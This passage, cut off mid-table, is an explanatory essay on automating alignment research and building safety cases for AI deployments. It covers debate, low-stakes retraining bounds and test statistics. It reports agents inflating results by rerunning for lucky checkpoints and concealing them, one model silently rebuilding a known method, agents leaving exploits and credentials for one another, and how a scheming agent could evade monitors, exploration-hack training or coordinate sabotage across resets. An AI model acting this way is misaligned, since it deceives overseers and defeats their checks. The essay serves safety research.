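5. The agents therefore have to perform the fuzzy tasks well the first time, and nobody yet has a reliable way to train them to do so.

There is already some evidence for the third step. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on harder tasks that a program can't easily check.

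Human research contains undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find:

- Training rewards agents for research that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss.
- Agents make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
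- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes.
- Agents can produce far more research, which makes it harder to see how the pieces depend on one another.
- The case for a superhuman system's safety may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Training a model on human approval could make its research look much more reliable than it is. Suppose a model's research contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 10 obvious and 90 subtle errors remain.

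| | Errors | Caught by reviewers | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| After training | 100 | 18 | 82 |

The research has improved, but much less than it appears. Reviewers find 82% fewer errors, while the number they miss has fallen by only 18%.

The worry about arguments that people can't follow has a partial parallel in mathematics. Some formal proofs are too long for anyone to read, but a proof checker can confirm every step. No similar program can check the claim that a model which behaves well in tests will keep doing so after its release.

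The fourth step, on feedback, depends on how science usually corrects itself. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists held this belief for decades and gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Their mistake harmed nobody, but a company that is wrong about whether its model is scheming may find out only when the model acts on its plans.

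The plan also has to work repeatedly, because each generation of agents helps assess the next. If every handover had an independent 5% chance of releasing a scheming model, ten handovers would have about a 40% chance of releasing at least one. Once released, a scheming model could dishonestly assess later generations as part of the research team.

### Ten studies with one flaw

Research can also mislead when each study correctly reports its own uncertainty. Suppose a company has ten studies that all conclude its next model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

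$$0.2^{10}\approx 0.0000001,$$

or about one in 10 million. But if there is a 10% chance that they all share a flaw that makes them wrong, the chance is at least 10%, about a million times higher.

Nobody could see this difference by examining the studies one at a time. Each study would still be wrong 20% of the time overall if it had an 11% chance of an independent error when there is no shared flaw.

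| Number of studies | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

When studies share a method that might have a fatal flaw, studies after the second add very little. Using a different method would help much more. If five studies use one method and five use another, and each method has an independent 10% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all ten are wrong falls to about 1%.

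Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the *persona selection model*, in which a model acts out one of the characters it learned from its training text. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong. The connections between studies can also change suddenly. For instance, many studies might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, and they would all fail once a model learned how.

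Some shared assumptions are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique, but a large collection of AI-written papers could contain many that are hard to find. A company could ask an agent to choose a few key papers for people to examine closely, but it would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from existing safety cases, which use diagrams to show how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

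### Success rates by type of research

Most evidence on AI doing research comes from AI research in general, not from alignment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's coding agents speed up its work and where their performance remains uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help.

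| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise doesn't measure only the agents' improvement. Many of the other tasks may have succeeded with some help. In September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

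Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models for users. A task can therefore be hard even when success is as clear as whether code works. The coding failures, though more frequent, may be less dangerous because people usually notice them, whereas a training run appears to be going well when a monitor overlooks a problem.

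### Trying to match a recent human invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether agents can invent a training method. The agents had to improve on a strong existing method, and the researchers compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for training, and no internet access.

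On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and part of the gain came from steps outside the task's rules. After adjusting for both, the researchers put the figure at 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns. As in program search, the best score from several noisy runs tends to overstate real performance, so a reader who sees only that run can easily mistake random variation for improvement.

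This was a well-defined task with a numerical score, and the researchers caught the inflated results. But they had to check every claim, and reading the write-ups alone would not have been enough.

Two newer models did better, though they had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments, so knowing the right idea was not enough to carry it out.

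### Open-ended research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no score to improve, and had the papers' authors grade the answers. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

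For each of the two questions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional money for experiments. Its task was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1.

The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

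The agents rejected promising hypotheses after the first bad results from small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers identified many of the problems that human experts later raised. The two agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. When one outside reviewing tool was much more lenient than the others, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

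In the paper on unusual data, the agent tried several signals, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who had posed the question, called this "a huge leap". In a safety assessment, the same mistake would be to try six tests for deception, find nothing and conclude that the model is honest, when the tests may have been too weak to detect deception.

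Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to make results look better than they were. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. The models or the tasks may explain the difference. An agent trying to raise a score can gain from lucky reruns, while the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could finish by reporting a negative result.

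Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures, but developers have released stronger models since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so tests from the summer may already understate what agents can do.

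### Agents that optimise an alignment metric

Agents have done better on an alignment problem with a numerical score. Wen and colleagues (2026) ran agents in parallel to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. This is a small-scale version of people trying to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents outperformed a limited human baseline.

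The usual measure in this field is the *performance gap recovered*, from earlier work by Burns and colleagues. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of test questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 90% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model reaches 81% after learning from the weak model's answers, the training has recovered 21 of the 30 missing percentage points:

$$\frac{81-60}{90-60}=70\%.$$

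An agent can do part of this research by trying many training methods and keeping whichever scores highest. But researchers can calculate the scores only because they have the correct answers. They won't have answers to questions that are too hard for people, so somebody will have to judge whether a method that scored 70% on questions with known answers still works on the harder ones.

Leike acknowledged this limit when explaining why automated alignment researchers worked on weak supervision. Leike wrote on X that most alignment research is not very crisp and that evaluating it takes research taste. Progress on weak supervision would let the agents take on fuzzier problems.

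Bowkis and colleagues worry about agents starting to design the metrics as well. In this case, a person chose the metric, and other people have had time to criticise it. If an agent invents a metric with a hidden flaw, all the research that optimises for it inherits the flaw, much like the ten studies in the earlier example.

### The case for automation

In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, described an early version of the plan, which was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. He was optimistic mainly because he thought checking research was easier than producing it. People could then benefit from a system with better ideas than their own, as long as they could still recognise good ideas.

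Supporters of this plan expect people to keep evaluating the important results for some time after agents take over much of the work. Those people could then notice recurring errors and change the agents' instructions. Supporters also think that most of the fuzzy decisions in a project don't matter much, but they concede that there has been little progress in making models better at fuzzy tasks.

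In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks "we have a real shot" but sees many ways to fail. He would begin with empirical research, because experiments give clearer feedback than conceptual arguments. If that went well, the resulting agents could help with the conceptual problems too.

In the next essay in the series, Carlsmith agrees that safety has to carry over from situations people can test to ones they can't, without room for mistakes, but adds that people sometimes manage this. You can be confident that your best friend wouldn't kill you, even if they've never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. AI agents could also test a model's behaviour in a vast range of safe situations, far more thoroughly than anyone could test a person.

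Carlsmith's view also weakens the calculation with ten handovers. Each new generation poses a new risk, but a successful handover gives researchers evidence that their methods work and a trustworthy agent to help assess the next generation. The risk could therefore fall with each handover instead of staying at 5%.

### How well the case holds up

The experiments partly support the claim that checking is easier than producing. The experts who graded the two papers easily recognised weak work, and AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A test would need to include some good papers to show whether AI reviewers can tell them from bad ones.

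The human graders had an unusual advantage because they had spent months on the same questions. Epoch AI's researchers also had a successful human method for comparison. When agents work on a problem that nobody has solved, reviewers will have neither that experience nor a successful method to compare against.

Checking can also become most of the human work, even when a paper is easier to check than to produce. If a paper takes two days to check and agents write 1,000 papers a year, checking them all takes about nine full-time people. A company could check only the papers it relies on most, but choosing those is also a fuzzy task.

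The claim that most fuzzy decisions don't matter much is plausible for any single experiment. One critic has objected that such decisions run through the whole research process, so people can't pick out the fuzzy parts and check only those. This objection is stronger when many copies of an agent make the same decision. For example, a revealing file name that spoils one result when one agent uses it in one test could spoil all the tests if every copy did the same.

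The evidence that AI can do alignment research is strongest for tasks with measurable results. Agents already do useful work when they have a score to improve, and researchers can rerun the winning method to check that its result wasn't luck. But none of these studies tested whether an agent can correctly judge that a more advanced model is safe, and such a test would have required knowing whether the model was safe.

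Bowkis and colleagues also lack direct evidence for their argument, because nobody can count the errors that everyone missed. They show how honest research could go wrong but not how often it would. To find out, they suggest giving non-experts AI help with problems that experts can grade, or having agents repeat finished projects that the models haven't seen. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with an agent's help.

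If the second team found 45 of 50 hidden errors, the measured catch rate for errors of that kind would be 90%. The rate could be much lower for errors that survived training because reviewers kept missing them. It could be lower still for errors introduced by a scheming agent, which could do excellent work on 99 studies and mislead its developers only when interpreting the one they use to decide whether to release its successor.

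## What a safety case must show for each kind of use

A safety case for a search-and-filter use doesn't have to show that the model is honest, or even good at the task. For example, if a proof checker accepts a proof, the proof is valid whoever wrote it. A safety case for a high-repetition use, such as customer service, has to be mostly about the model itself, because nobody checks the model's answers before they take effect.

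### The two arguments side by side

| | Search-and-filter use | High-repetition use |
|---|---|---|
| Why bad outputs seldom take effect | The filter rejects them | The model seldom produces them in real conditions |
| Why a bad attempt or output does little harm | Each attempt runs in isolation | Limits on the model's actions cap the worst error |
| Why harm doesn't build up | Accepted outputs are safe to use | People find and correct errors quickly |
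| What people have to trust | The filter and the isolation | The model, within those limits |

A safety case can leave the model untrusted only if the filter works even on attempts designed to deceive the filter. A proof checker's developers can argue this from how the kernel works. A test suite's developers can't, so they have to measure how often it passes bad attempts, preferably using attempts by people or models trying to get past it. A search also tends to select attempts that scoring errors have helped, so the winner needs a fresh test.

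All three claims have to hold in a search-and-filter use. An attempt could delete somebody's files before a perfect filter rejects its output, and the accepted output could be a working recipe for a poison even if every attempt was perfectly isolated.

In a high-repetition use, strength in one claim can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a shop can accept more wrong refunds if it corrects them quickly. But the safety case still needs a separate limit on how bad the worst error can be, because some errors can't be corrected.

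### How isolation changes what a clean test shows

Developers sometimes test whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure, by dividing the task into milestones. They start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone and see whether it reaches the next one.

Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten tests at each. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many further attempts, each a single try at one milestone, a company could allow while being 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The company could allow 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

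The difference is large because an agent that starts again after every failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. If the chance of success at each milestone is 5%, the first agent has about a 0.06% chance of finishing in 100 attempts and the second has a 74% chance.

The OpenAI agents that left exploits and credentials for one another carried progress over between attempts, even though each run was separate. A company that relies on isolation therefore has to clear shared storage as well as restart the agent after each attempt.

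The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests don't check this assumption. The assumption would fail if the agent deliberately did badly in tests, or if something the tests lacked, such as an open internet connection, made several milestones easy at once.

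### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Safety cases for high-repetition uses are simplest in Christiano's low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions never matters much. People care only about the model's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its own training or take control from people before retraining can change its behaviour.

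Christiano's formal version compares a model with an *aligned* one, meaning one that does what people want. The goal is for the total shortfall in value to be at most

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T}).$$

- ρ (rho) is the most that a single decision can change the outcome, provided the AI behaves well afterwards.
- k is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. The company has time to train on everything up to one decision before the model makes the decision k steps later.
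- T is the total number of decisions.
- O means that the shortfall grows no faster than a fixed multiple of the expression in brackets.

Because the total grows with the square root of T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. Suppose a decision can cost at most $100, the delay is ten decisions, and the fixed multiple is one. The bound is $100,000 for 10,000 decisions, or $10 each, and $1 million for a million decisions, or $1 each. If one decision could instead destroy a $10 million database, the bound for 10,000 decisions would be $10 billion, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

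If a customer service agent handles 20,000 conversations a day and the company retrains it once a week, the delay k is about 140,000 conversations. A busy service has to correct its agent faster than a quiet one to get the same guarantee.

### Why retraining can handle changing inputs

A safety case usually has to explain why a model that did well in tests will also do well on untested inputs. In a low-stakes setting, the company can train the model on the decisions that come up in use. If customers start asking about a new kind of ticket, the agent may answer badly for a while, but it then learns from those conversations. Each bad answer does little harm, so the total harm while it learns stays small.

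At each decision, Christiano compares the model's choice with the aligned model's choice, assuming that everything afterwards goes well. The differences add up to the total shortfall, so training the model to make each decision well reduces the total directly, without anyone having to predict future decisions.

The square root comes from the theory of *online learning*, in which a system learns from one decision after another. The proof requires a *convex* measure of error, shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill leads to the lowest point. A neural network's error has many valleys, and training can stop in one that isn't the lowest.

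For neural networks, then, the bound is only a heuristic. Christiano still expects something similar to hold. If training can't find the best possible network, that limits misaligned models as well as aligned ones, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This argument works only if an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one, which nobody has proved.

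The bound also assumes that the company can score every decision correctly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a version for imperfect scoring:

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\varepsilon' T).$$

ε′ (epsilon) is the share of decisions the model still gets wrong after training has gone as well as it can. Retraining doesn't remove these mistakes, because the scoring doesn't penalise them. The table continues the $100 example with ε′ at 0.1%.

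| Decisions | Cost of learning | Cost of mistakes the scoring misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 100 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 10 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |

At first, most of the harm comes from mistakes the AI makes while learning, but in the long run it comes from mistakes that nobody recognises. If a company's agent pays too many large refunds and the company never finds out, retraining the agent every hour won't fix the problem. Christiano also warns that even when each decision has low stakes, thousands of small steps could lead to disaster if people can't understand what the AI is doing.

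Some decisions, such as whether to release a new model, are clearly outside the low-stakes setting. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have sketched a safety case that depends on the low-stakes setting. They imagine a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company. Their main worry is sabotage, such as faked data or false claims in a paper.

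People may be unable to judge such an agent's work directly, so the company trains it through *debate*. In a typical debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human, or a model imitating a human, decides who wins. An honest debater should have an advantage because an equally capable opponent is looking for flaws in every argument. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point, so the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument.

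The agent works in an offline datacentre. Developers send in a question that would take a person one or two weeks to answer, and the agent works on it for a fixed time, such as 12 hours. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the whole datacentre. A separately trained checker holds several debates about the paper, and the developers use it only if every debate finds it true.

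The safety case needs four claims:

1. **Training has taught the agent to debate well.** Neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. This could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out.
2. **An agent that debates well gives mostly correct answers.** A debater might still win with an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. Judges might also share a bias. Their random mistakes should even out during training, but a shared bias would not.
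3. **The error rate stays low in use.** Debates continue to score the agent's actions while it works, and the company keeps retraining it on the results.
4. **The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.** The agent would need a certain number of bad actions to sabotage a paper without the checker noticing, and it is very unlikely to take that many in one run.

This case combines parts of both arguments in the comparison table. The isolated datacentre and the checker would suit a search-and-filter use, but the developers also rely on the agent's error rate because they can't fully trust the checker.

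### Counting the bad actions needed for harm

Buhl and colleagues propose a calculation for the fourth claim but give no numbers. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, each has a 0.1% chance of being bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. The agent then takes one bad action per run on average. If errors are independent, it takes ten or more bad actions in about one of every 10 million runs.

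This result depends on the reset. If the agent could carry its work over between runs, it would take 10,000 actions over ten runs. On average, ten of them would be bad, and the chance of at least ten bad ones would be about 54%.

Coordinated errors weaken the argument even more. Suppose the agent behaves perfectly in nine runs out of ten and takes ten bad actions in the other. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but it succeeds at sabotage in 10% of runs, almost a million times as often as with independent errors.

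| How the errors occur | Chance of at least ten bad actions |
|---|---|
| Independently, with a reset after every run | About 1 in 10 million per run |
| Independently, with no reset for ten runs | 54% over the ten runs |
| Ten at a time, in one run out of ten | 10% per run |

With an average of one bad action per run, the highest possible chance is 10%. To guarantee a chance of no more than one in 10 million, however the errors are distributed, the company would need an error rate of one in a billion.

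Buhl and colleagues regard coordinated errors as the main threat to this part of the case. A scheming agent could act badly only when the debates can't catch it, and retraining wouldn't correct this behavior. UK AISI's alignment team explains in its research agenda that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, but in the worst case the model chooses when to fail.

Resets may not prevent coordination across runs either, because the agent could interfere with the reset. Two runs could also coordinate without exchanging messages, because the same model might work out the same plan in both. A team could reduce this risk by making harm require more bad actions. If sabotage took 100 bad actions instead of ten, the worst case would fall from 10% of runs to 1%.

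### What changes when the stakes are high

If one or two bad actions can cause a catastrophe, the last two claims fail, because retraining comes too late and even a tiny error rate could allow a catastrophic action. Buhl and colleagues discuss ways to extend their approach but are "far from confident" in them.

One option is to have the agent propose many actions and debate them before it carries any out. This resembles a search-and-filter use in which each attempt is a proposal. It would give the company a chance to reject a bad action, but a model that always errs in a particular situation might propose only bad actions there.

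They also hope to find methods that reveal the situations in which a model would behave badly. These would help detect exploration hacking, and the company could use them to create realistic training examples before deployment. The most serious errors may also be the easiest for human judges to recognise, in which case the errors left after training would be mostly harmless. That seems plausible for accidents, but a scheming model would look for serious errors that the judges would miss.

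UK AISI suggests averaging many outputs, so that nobody acts on any single response. This would work well against random errors but not against errors that all copies of the model share.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with the techniques available in 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production, although researchers had made progress in limited settings.

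### What a clean test record proves

Safety cases for both kinds of use need evidence about rare failures. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

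Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety tests.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 |

The tests with 520 and 2,100 questions are real, and the second was the largest of the eight that Kaur examined. A company that wants to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 30,000 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about one in 6,300.

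The same rule applies to filters. To show by testing that a filter accepts fewer than one bad attempt in a million, a developer would have to give it about three million bad attempts and see it reject them all. That many tests may be practical if the filter is a fast computer program, but not if it is a human reviewer.

Many tests are less independent than they look. Developers often write a few templates and produce many versions of each, so a model that handles one version tends to handle the others. Suppose each template has 25 versions and the correlation between their results is 0.1. By a standard approximation that Kaur uses, 520 tests count as only about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from one in 174 to about one in 50.

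The tests also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared the questions in two safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real user requests and found that the benchmark questions were much more like one another than like the user requests. But these requests came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still resemble what attackers ask. No large public collection of real attacks exists to check this.

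Kaur doesn't conclude that safety benchmarks are useless. A clean record on 520 questions is fairly strong evidence that a model fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1%, but it is almost no evidence that the model fails once in 20,000 times rather than once in 10,000.

### Replaying real conversations

A safety case for a high-repetition use needs an estimate of how often the model will fail with its actual users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to make this estimate before release. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write its own. Graders count how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour occur, such as lying about tool use. After the release, OpenAI compares the predictions with what the model does in real conversations.

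Across several releases, predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If ten in 100,000 answers were bad, the prediction might have been 15 in 100,000. GPT-5.2, the model being tested, classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of some traditional tests. This similarity makes it harder for a model to behave well only when it detects a test.

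Some predictions were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Differences between the simulated tools and the real ones seem to have caused most of the largest errors. Changes in what users asked mattered less.

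The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles 10 million messages a day, it could miss a kind of failure that happens up to 50 times a day. That may be acceptable for a small factual error but not for instructions on making a weapon. OpenAI still recommends tests designed to find rare and serious failures.

### Reliability too high to test

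Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the common requirement that a civil aircraft system cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from each system that just met the requirement.

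Littlewood and Strigini show that a program that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running at least as long again before its first failure, if there is no other evidence about its reliability. To have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours without failing, it would need to have already run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. In one command and control system, the average time between failures increased 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

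Littlewood and Strigini find that other evidence can help, but none of it is enough to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Good development methods have too short a record to support such a claim. Proofs apply to a formal description of the program, which may not match the real world. Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a second version adds less protection than it would if the versions failed independently.

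Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought its basic message still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more tests, but more of the doubt then concerned the simulation and the software that decides whether a result is correct. The same problem applies to AI agents. A company can run a million simulated customer conversations, but they won't reveal a kind of failure that the grader doesn't detect.

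They also denied setting a fixed limit for all software. What testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that even the aviation figure is a target for the safety argument, not a measured result. Alignment researchers don't have the data to calculate a comparable figure, since AI systems keep changing and nobody can list all the ways they might fail.

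The computer scientist Boaz Barak uses commercial aviation to show how safe a high-stakes industry can become. According to his essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. But the industry took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about 100, and AI developers have much less time. They also have no single outcome to track that is comparable to whether a plane landed safely.

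Showing in advance that a new aircraft meets that standard would take about 48 million flights without a fatal accident. Aviation could build up its record over decades because each new aircraft has much in common with earlier ones. AI companies replace their models every few months, and it is unclear how much of one model's record applies to the next.

### Looking for the rare cases

Random tests are especially poor at finding failures that occur only in unusual situations. If a situation arises once in a million conversations, 30,000 random tests have only a 3% chance of including it.

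*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a result of this kind about people and AI systems that try to agree by sampling possible situations. If their beliefs differ only about something rare, the number of samples they need may grow exponentially with the number of possible situations. Nayebi concludes that with limited samples, reward hacking is "globally inevitable" because the samples don't adequately cover rare situations with high losses.

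The proof shows that such cases exist but not how common they are in practice, so "inevitable" may be too strong for any particular system. Nayebi's practical advice, to concentrate oversight on the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering everything evenly, is more convincing.

Suppose one in 10,000 people who contact an airline's agent is a stranger asking for another passenger's address. The airline could test the agent on 3,000 varied requests of this kind. If the agent refuses them all, its failure rate on such requests is below about one in 1,000, so it reveals an address to a stranger in fewer than one in 10 million conversations. The airline would need about 30 million random conversations to show the same thing.

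The airline gets this result only if it has thought of the situation, knows how common such requests are, and has tests that cover the ways people make them.

The quality of the search for failures matters as well as the number of tests. Kaur gives the example of a team of testers who would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If they fail to break a model, the odds that it is safe increase ninefold. It would take about 4,400 ordinary test questions without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But to know how good the testers are, a company has to try them on models it already knows to be unsafe.

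### Needing less reliability from the model

If nobody can show that a model is reliable enough, a company can change the system to depend less on the model's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this for software in general. They cite British nuclear guidelines that barred safety cases from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it has to act. A power station that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

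An AI company could do the same. Suppose an agent tries to make a disastrous payment once in 10,000 cases, and a separate program that blocks large payments fails once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, a disastrous payment goes through once in 100 million cases. The company would need about 30,000 tests of each part without a failure, instead of 300 million tests of the whole system.

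The two parts must be different enough to plausibly fail independently. A simple program that compares each payment with a fixed limit won't share the agent's misunderstandings, and engineers can check it by reading its code. But the agent must not be able to change the limit or find another way to pay.

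## Which oversight fits which task, and where two classes are too few

A company needs to know more than whether an AI use is search-and-filter or high-repetition to choose how to supervise it. Looking for proofs and practising hacking on a simulated network are both search-and-filter uses, because the AI needs only one success and a computer can check a proof or a captured flag exactly. But a failed proof wastes some computing, while some attempts at hacking exercises reached real companies in 2026.

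### Seven cases and six properties

| Use | Side effects of an attempt | Filter's false-pass rate | Worst single output | Finding and undoing errors | Shared causes of failure | Do outputs feed one large decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | None if isolated | Near zero for proofs, higher for statements | A valid proof of the wrong statement | Easy for proofs, slow for statements | A bug in the checker | Seldom |
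| Materials discovery | Some powder and furnace time | Substantial at most stages | A recipe for a poison | Slow, needs experts | Errors in the stability calculation | Sometimes |
| Program search | None if isolated | Low for ordinary bugs, high for exploits | A hidden security hole | Fast for crashes, slow for holes | A flaw in the evaluator | Seldom |
| Customer service | Every output takes effect | No filter | A leaked address | Fast if a customer complains | One wrong answer given to many people | No |
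| Monitoring | Blocked work, false accusations | Varies, and rises when attackers adapt | One missed catastrophe | Misses may never come to light | Attackers copying what works | Seldom |
| Agents on live systems | Often permanent | Of little help, because harm comes first | A break-in at a real company | Sometimes months | One open connection | No |
| Alignment research | Few for ideas, more for experiments | Unknown for fuzzy judgements | A wrong verdict on a new model | Possibly too late | A shared theory or method | Yes |

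Materials discovery and theorem proving are both searches, but mistakes are much harder to find in materials discovery. Anyone can recheck a stored proof by rerunning Lean, while a chemist rechecking a new material has to go back to the X-ray data or make a fresh sample.

Customer service and misuse monitoring are both highly repetitive uses of AI. But customers report some of a shop's errors, while the developer of a monitor has to search for the misuse it missed.

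Deciding whether a new model is safe fits neither class. It isn't a search-and-filter use, because no reliable filter exists for it, or a high-repetition use, because a company decides only once per model and can't offset a bad verdict with thousands of good ones.

Tasks with different labels can also need similar supervision. A search produced Google's job-assigning program, but now that the program is in use, it has to work on the first try, much like a customer service agent.

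A task's field isn't a reliable guide either. In healthcare, for example, Boaz Barak would call an AI that controls a surgical robot safety-critical, but not one that helps with paperwork.

### Choosing a method by its conditions

| Method | Works when | Good fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
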